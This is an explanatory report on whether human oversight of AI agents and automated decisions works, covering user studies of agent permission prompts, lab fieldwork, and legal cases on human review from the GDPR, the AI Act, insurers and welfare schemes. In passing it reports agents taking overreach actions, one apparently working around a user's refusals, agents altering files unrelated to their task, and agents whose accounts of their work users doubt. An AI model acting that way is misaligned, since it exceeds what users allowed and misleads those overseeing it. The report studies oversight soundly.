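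That does not prove that the groups felt the same, because groups of 34 to 44 people are too small to reveal a modest difference. Each participant also tried only one design, so they had nothing to compare it with. They gave their ratings before they saw the final list of actions that had gone ahead, so any surprise at that list could not affect the ratings.

Participants' confidence may have been more accurate than the blocking figures suggest. Yan had asked them beforehand whether they would want the assistant to take certain actions, ask first or never take them. About three-quarters of the outcomes matched those preferences, both for people who approved every action and for people with an automated reviewer, and the rate in the rules group was not reliably different. People who gave high ratings may therefore have been getting what they wanted, but a designer could not have used those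 ratings to tell which version kept the assistant to its task.

### What programmers report about their agents

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code, and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0 per cent said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6 per cent had doubted what an agent claimed to be doing. At least 41 of the 115 must therefore have given both answers.

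Both answers can be honest, because someone may understand an agent well enough to know that its account of its own work is unreliable. But the interviews suggest that people who report "full" understanding often understand only what they can see. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One could follow an agent's output but not what happened "under the hood", and another could not tell what an agent's helper agents were doing. People can probably claim full understanding more easily on a form than in a half-hour interview, where they have to defend the claim.

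The researchers put their questions about permissions to 107 of the respondents, leaving out those who had never noticed an agent asking for one.

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
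| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

Seventy-five people said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 51 said they read the requests carefully. Some of the others may look only at the part they consider important, since 31.8 per cent reported checking which file a request named. Salerno and colleagues think more people have become careless than say so. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands much less often as a session went on, which gives this view some support.

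Respondents were clearer about what they would never allow. Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only access, but 61.7 per cent would never give an agent sensitive data, and 58.9 per cent would never give it access to their email or other personal information. Most would therefore refuse to let an agent search their inbox, which is the first step in the Lisbon traveller's case. Only 23.4 per cent ruled out deletion altogether. This makes sense if people also consider what would be deleted and whether they could restore it, and one interviewee said they relied on backups for this reason.

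Designers can learn from such answers where people want limits, but not how people will respond when an agent asks for approval. In Yan's study, 33 of the 35 people who had written their own rules later approved at least one overreach action.

The interviews can also show why people clicked, which a usage log doesn't record. One practitioner said they had three hours to deliver some work, so they tested the code and shipped it without reading any of it. Another stopped caring about requests after seeing many similar ones. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a product should not treat repeated approvals as proof that the user wants the same decision in future.

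Yan, by contrast, suggests using a user's repeated decisions to propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. The two positions are compatible if the user has to confirm the proposed rule, although someone in a hurry may click through that confirmation too.

A refusal can be just as ambiguous, because a "no" to a single command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate options for these, so that users can choose between "don't read my password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password". One interviewee denied several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Other interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions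 but changed projects or files unrelated to the task.

Asked what they would like to change, 57.9 per cent of the survey's respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity and 56.1 per cent wanted finer controls. Yet 42.1 per cent already skipped some of the reasoning that agents display, because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A fuller record would help these people reconstruct a failure, but probably not notice one in time. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools rather than watch them constantly.

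All these people work in software and volunteered, many through professional contacts or online forums, so they may care more about permissions than most users do. Ordinary users of travel or shopping agents might answer quite differently.

### How people oversee agents in practice

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers and identified four forms of oversight, which Salerno and colleagues summarise as setting controls in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. In the newer survey, 50.5 per cent of respondents set limits beforehand, 69.2 per cent step in while the agent is working, and 52.3 per cent check the finished result. People evidently combine these methods, but one interviewee described "just cross[ing] my fingers", and 40.2 per cent of survey respondents also reported letting an agent run with little monitoring.

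These figures are based on what people say they do, so they don't measure how well it works. Direct observation can reveal more about that. Passi and Singh followed the team that caught an agent using one fly to represent a whole group. The team, in a computational biology laboratory, was testing how well coding agents perform its usual tasks.

In another task, an agent had to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the two front legs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. Only someone who knows how flies walk can do this check in seconds.

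An agent that passes data between the programming languages Python and MATLAB can attach every label to the neighbouring frame, because Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one. The code still runs without an error message, and the plot looks right. If a leg changed state every ten frames, this shift would mislabel one frame in ten. Even an expert looking at the plot could feel well informed and miss the problem.

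The team also debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A sparse prompt left the agent to work out more of the method itself, and in one small experiment it did slightly worse. A detailed prompt gave the researchers more influence over the method but used more computing, and the project's supervisor worried that it might "smuggle a solution" into the test. An ordinary user would be glad to supply the solution if it produced a better result, but spelling out every step would mean doing much of the work she wanted to hand over.

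This laboratory was evaluating agents, so its members had more reason and more time to retrace an agent's steps than people who only want a job finished. The fieldwork cannot show how often scientists miss such errors, but it shows that a seemingly quick look at a graph drew on considerable specialist knowledge.

### What people can and cannot report

People can describe their own reasons, preferences and limits, which often nobody else can do, but they cannot report their catch rate because they cannot count the bad actions they failed to notice. Suppose two users each remember stopping 5 bad actions, but one missed 5 others and the second missed 45. Their catch rates are 50 and 10 per cent, yet if neither discovered the misses, both would give an interviewer the same account. Asking how confident they are would not help much either, as the programmers who felt sure of their flawed code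 showed.

Surveys would reveal more if researchers asked about facts they can check. Hsu and colleagues suggest that auditors ask people how a feature works and compare the answers with what it does. A company could ask users of an agent whether "Needs approval" always produces a prompt, or whether a rule that allows "python" also lets the agent delete files. The share of wrong answers would measure part of the knowledge that effective control requires, which a question such as "Do you feel in control?" does not measure.

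### Whether felt control has a value of its own

Some psychologists think a feeling of control is worth having even when it is false. Ellen Langer, the psychologist who pioneered research on the illusion of control, says in CNN's *Illusion of control* that crossing and lift buttons with no function "do have a psychological effect". Klusowski and colleagues note that researchers have also proposed that the illusion benefits health and well-being, but their own experiments cast doubt on whether choice alone creates it.

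A better argument for felt control relies on real control rather than an illusion of it. A traveller may feel calmer because she knows she could stop her agent, even if she never does. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, forecasters had a real but small power to adjust the algorithm, and it helped them accept good advice.

Hsu and colleagues consider placebo controls on feeds rarely ethical, although they discuss the defence that people sometimes want to be deceived. They cite a 2013 survey in which 76 per cent of participants accepted placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help. They also imagine a user with an eating disorder who asks for more dieting videos and might later approve of the platform quietly ignoring her request. But people use feeds for many purposes, including following the news, so a company cannot assume that they would all agree to be deceived. In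 the dieting case, the platform could often protect the user just as well by telling her that it would not show more of those videos.

The harm done by a false sense of control depends on what people stop doing because of it. A pedestrian who presses a button that does nothing still waits for the light to change, but a traveller who believes her agent will ask before sending anything may leave it unsupervised in her inbox. Brandimarte and colleagues compare this to driving, which feels safer than flying although it is much more dangerous. They argue that being able to control some risks distracts people from the ones they can't control. Those include other drivers on the road and, in the traveller's case, what a hotel does with her passport number once it has it.

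False assurances can also discredit controls that work. Facebook once let users restrict posts to "Friends Only" but still shared the data with apps that those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. Hsu and colleagues suggest that such experiences may produce the reverse of a placebo effect, leading people to expect a setting to fail. Some people already believe that online tracking is inevitable, or that they still see personalised ads after turning them off. People who expect every setting to fail are unlikely to look for one that would keep an AI agent out of their email.

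## Legal and administrative records on human review of decisions about people

A loan applicant rejected by a bank's software has three main controls as a decision subject. She can sometimes opt out of automated processing beforehand, ask for a person to review the decision, or contest the result. These controls usually come from the law rather than the product, which gives her no agent to stop or setting to change. Asking for a review and contesting the result both pass her case to someone else, usually an employee of the organisation that rejected her, so her control is limited by that employee's control over the decision. Legislators and courts have therefore had to decide what a reviewer must do for the review to count as human involvement.

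### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, raises four questions in turn.

1. Does the decision have a legal effect on the person, such as ending a contract, or a similarly significant effect, such as an automatic refusal of credit?
2. Does the organisation base the decision solely on automated processing?
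3. If so, does an exception apply? The organisation may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.
4. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, does it let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision?

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), explains that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and that a symbolic gesture does not count as human intervention.

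Real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, and the applicant then loses the article's right to demand a human review. This gives organisations an incentive to present cursory checks, such as a bank employee's glance at each refusal, as real involvement. An applicant who wants a proper review may first have to argue that the check she got was only a token one.

Another way to avoid the article was to split the decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had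 found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain it without the ruling. The Court wanted to close this gap. Under the ruling, the test is how much the score influenced the outcome, regardless of who formally made the decision, but the Court set no threshold. A lender that refuses 99 of every 100 people with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, but one that refuses 60 could argue that it does not.

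In February 2025, the same court clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests. Telling someone that an old address lowered their score gives them something specific to contest, unlike telling them only that they have "insufficient creditworthiness".

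### The Uber and Ola drivers

Four drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Uber maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 and found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard these drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

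The court expected Uber to prove that the review was real, which matters because only Uber had the records. It also treated hearing the driver as part of a real review. A reviewer who sees only the signals that triggered a fraud alert is likely to agree with it, but the driver might explain that he had just changed phones.

In related cases, drivers asked Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola for their personal data and for information about systems that affected their work, such as those for matching and ratings. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions.

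Drivers may find such cases harder to win under the GDPR changes that the European Commission has proposed in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases. At present, an equally effective human alternative can be evidence that automation was not necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, such an alternative would no longer be enough by itself, so Uber could more easily defend automated fraud detection. Employers could also resist a worker's request for data if they thought the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

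The institute is close to the trade unions, and its study predicts how companies would argue, which is easier than predicting how courts would rule. The change may also never happen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found in March that a compromise text in the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October and that the European Parliament will probably settle its own in February 2027. The existing article applies until the two agree on a law.

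### British and Californian rules

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies.

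The act also removes the general prohibition, except for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations, and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the result. Most of these protections help only people who know about the decision and ask, whereas the European prohibition also covers people who never complain.

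California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more precisely. Its regulations cover significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, and businesses already using automated tools for them must comply from 1 January 2027. A human counts as involved only if that person

- knows how to interpret and use the tool's output
- analyses the output and any other relevant information
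- has the authority to make or change the decision.

If nobody meets this standard, the business must generally tell people about the tool in advance and let them opt out. It may refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. An opt-out prevents the tool from making the decision, but a job applicant who appeals may succeed after somebody else has got the job.

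These rules describe the reviewer's powers and duties, which an organisation can document without knowing whether its reviews work. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Europe's AI Act also regulates the system that the reviewer uses. *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though policing and border control may be exempt.

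The article names automation bias and requires makers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, since a reviewer who knows about the bias can still have too little time to check each file carefully. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on makers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the maker of a credit-scoring system can train its customers and put a warning on the screen, but the bank using the system sets its reviewers' workload.

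As of 27 July 2026, the text of Article 14 was unchanged, but its application date had moved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the article to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's third annex, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system before December 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying.

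The same regulation weakened a related duty. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that understanding. The World Economic Forum article on oversight points out that even the stronger rules could guarantee only that a reviewer could intervene, not that the reviewer would still recognise when to do so.

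### What a regulator looks for

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out what effective review requires in practice. The paper does not interpret the law, but it goes further than the laws in describing the reviewer's working conditions. It adopts four requirements close to those of Langer and colleagues, including that the reviewer's intentions fit the role.

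From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they could get. Advisers could change the category but had little freedom to do so. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers had changed the algorithm's category in 0.58 per cent of cases.

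That figure limits how many of the algorithm's errors the advisers can have corrected. They made 58 changes in 10,000 cases. Those changes could have corrected every error if the algorithm had miscategorised only 58 people, but at most 5.8 per cent of its errors if it had miscategorised 1,000. Nobody can tell from the 0.58 per cent how often the algorithm was wrong, though an algorithm that sorted people's prospects into three categories is unlikely to have been right 99 times in 100.

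The EDPS also cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. As with the approval rates for coding agents, that figure alone does not show whether the officers were careless.

Reviewers may also have goals that conflict with accuracy. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with annual tax records. It often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and legitimately claimed benefits for the other six, this calculation would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income in 13 of them. An employee who compared the result with her payslips would have seen the mistake. The EDPS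 notes that performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and that many employees processed the notices without proper review.

Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment likewise put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Training reviewers to recognize automation bias would not solve this problem, because they were doing what their employer wanted.

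The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that auditors examine how uncritically reviewers rely on the system, whether they have time to intervene, and whether they would do better to record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. It also recommends that organisations publish the results of tests of their oversight and, where staff depend heavily on the system's recommendations, treat the system as if it decided alone. This last step would remove much of the advantage of employing token reviewers, but companies can ignore it because it is only advice.

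### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published one of the clearest records of how long reviewers take. The US health insurer Cigna used software to check whether it would pay for a test or treatment given the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed off denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

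At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of work. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, which is roughly 45 doctors working full time for the two months. The doctors were qualified and could have approved the claims, so they had the authority and competence that the legal tests require, but they could not have considered all the relevant data about a patient in 1.2 seconds.

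Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it handled routine claims after patients had been treated. The process therefore did not deny anyone care, but it could leave a patient with the bill. A quick review can be adequate if the rule is clear and the software applies it correctly. The published figures don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

### What people win on appeal

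Appeal records seem more encouraging. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed requests for advance approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose. In 2023, insurers denied 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those appealed. The data do not separate decisions that involved AI from others.

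A person who appealed therefore had a very good chance of winning, but only about 10 in every 100 denials changed. The other 90 include correct denials and cases where the person gave up or found another treatment. An overturned denial is not always the insurer's mistake, since a doctor may have supplied a missing document with the appeal.

To estimate how many denials are wrong, someone has to examine a random sample of all denials, contested or not. The inspector general of the US health department did this with denials from one week in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. That error rate is serious but far below the 82 per cent one might infer from the appeals.

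Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short older patients' rehabilitation. They put its error rate at over 90 per cent, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. If the plaintiffs' figures are accurate, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win about 18. The figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

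The four imaginary agencies below each refuse 1,000 applications. For simplicity, reviewers overturn only refusals that really were wrong.

| Agency | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 12 |
| B | 300 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 292 |
| C | 20 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 15 |
| D | 300 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 295 |

Agency C could truthfully cite its low overturn rate as evidence of sound decisions, and agency D could publish the same rate. A low rate does mean that appeals changed few decisions. An agency that defends an error-prone system by pointing to its appeals process can't also present a low overturn rate as good news, because that defence depends on appeals correcting errors.

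The overturn rate also depends on what the reviewing body counts as an overturned decision. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles content moderation disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act, reported in 2025 that it had ruled against the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions. Many of these were default decisions, which it made in the user's favor because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Default decisions show how platforms treat the appeals body, but they don't show whether the original removals were right.

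### Appeals against a bad rule

A reviewer can apply a rule correctly and still leave an injustice uncorrected, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to select claims for manual checks. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials who checked the highest-scoring claims were not told why those claims had scored high, so they could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

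Parents who had made small mistakes, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, often had to repay the whole year's benefit. Many appealed, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. As a result, the parents' success rate on appeal in 2018 would have given little sign of a scandal. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

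Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even after people won appeals against their debts. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled in 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his rulings in a higher court, where they would have been public and could have set a precedent. It kept raising debts the same way until late 2019, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people. Human review worked for the people who appealed to Carney but did nothing for people with identical debts who had not appealed.

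### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, thinks such failures are a reason to stop relying on human oversight as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore give governments and vendors a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because a human appears to be in charge. If something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that human, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

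The second argument is more original because it implies that a useless safeguard is worse than none. Without the reviewer, a government would have to defend the algorithm itself. A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling fits this account. The court let judges consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court reasoned in part that the score would be only one factor and the judge would still make the final decision.

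A newer example is a Medicare trial that began in six US states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments and earn a share of the spending they prevent. The government says that licensed clinicians make the decision to deny. These clinicians may decide carefully, but the companies that provide them profit from denials, so they may not have the fitting intentions that the EDPS calls for.

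These cases do not prove that a government unable to promise human review would have abandoned its algorithm. It might have used the algorithm with no review at all. Green's first argument also has an important exception, because some reviewers do correct machine errors in real work.

The best evidence comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with the scores that a working system would have shown. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

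Nobody had warned the Allegheny workers about the fault or asked them to look for errors. But they had details from the call and access to the family's records, so they could form a view of the case without the score. Polish advisers also met jobseekers in person, but their managers did not want changes. Cigna's doctors had authority but no time, and Dutch officials had files that did not give the reason for suspicion. The difference in results is consistent with the claim that review works when the reviewer has authority, time and independent information. But the Allegheny study covers one office and one type of fault, and the workers might have missed a subtler error.

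In 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review and accepted that this would mean more mistakes.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

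Users appealed just under 3 per cent of removals in both periods, but the share of appeals they won doubled. Human review before removal had apparently been preventing many mistakes, and human review on appeal corrected some of the mistakes made without it. YouTube had also told its software to remove more borderline videos, so the missing reviewers were not the only cause. Users did not contest the other 97 per cent or so of removals, so the table shows little about errors among those.

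Appeals may also work better than routine checks because reviewers see errors more often. A clerk who confirms hundreds of mostly correct decisions is like the baggage screeners, who missed more targets when they saw few of them. On appeal, someone has already claimed that the decision is wrong and usually explained why. If 1 in 50 routine decisions is wrong but half of the appealed ones are, a reviewer of appeals sees 25 times as many errors per file. Making it easier to appeal would therefore put human attention where it is most useful, although a smaller share of appeals would succeed if more people with weak cases appealed.

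Even good appeals would not fully address Green's objection, because they cannot settle whether a government should use the algorithm at all. Green proposes that an agency be required to justify using the algorithm first and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Elected politicians can also approve bad systems, and a reviewer who does well in a trial may do worse under a full workload. But the burden of proof would fall on the agency, which has the data and money to run a test.

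The test can be simple. Poland's employment ministry could have given 50 advisers 20 files each to review at their normal pace, with 100 wrong categories planted among the 1,000 files. If the advisers had corrected only 6 of them, the ministry would have known before the launch that the advisers' power to override the algorithm would protect very few jobseekers from its errors.
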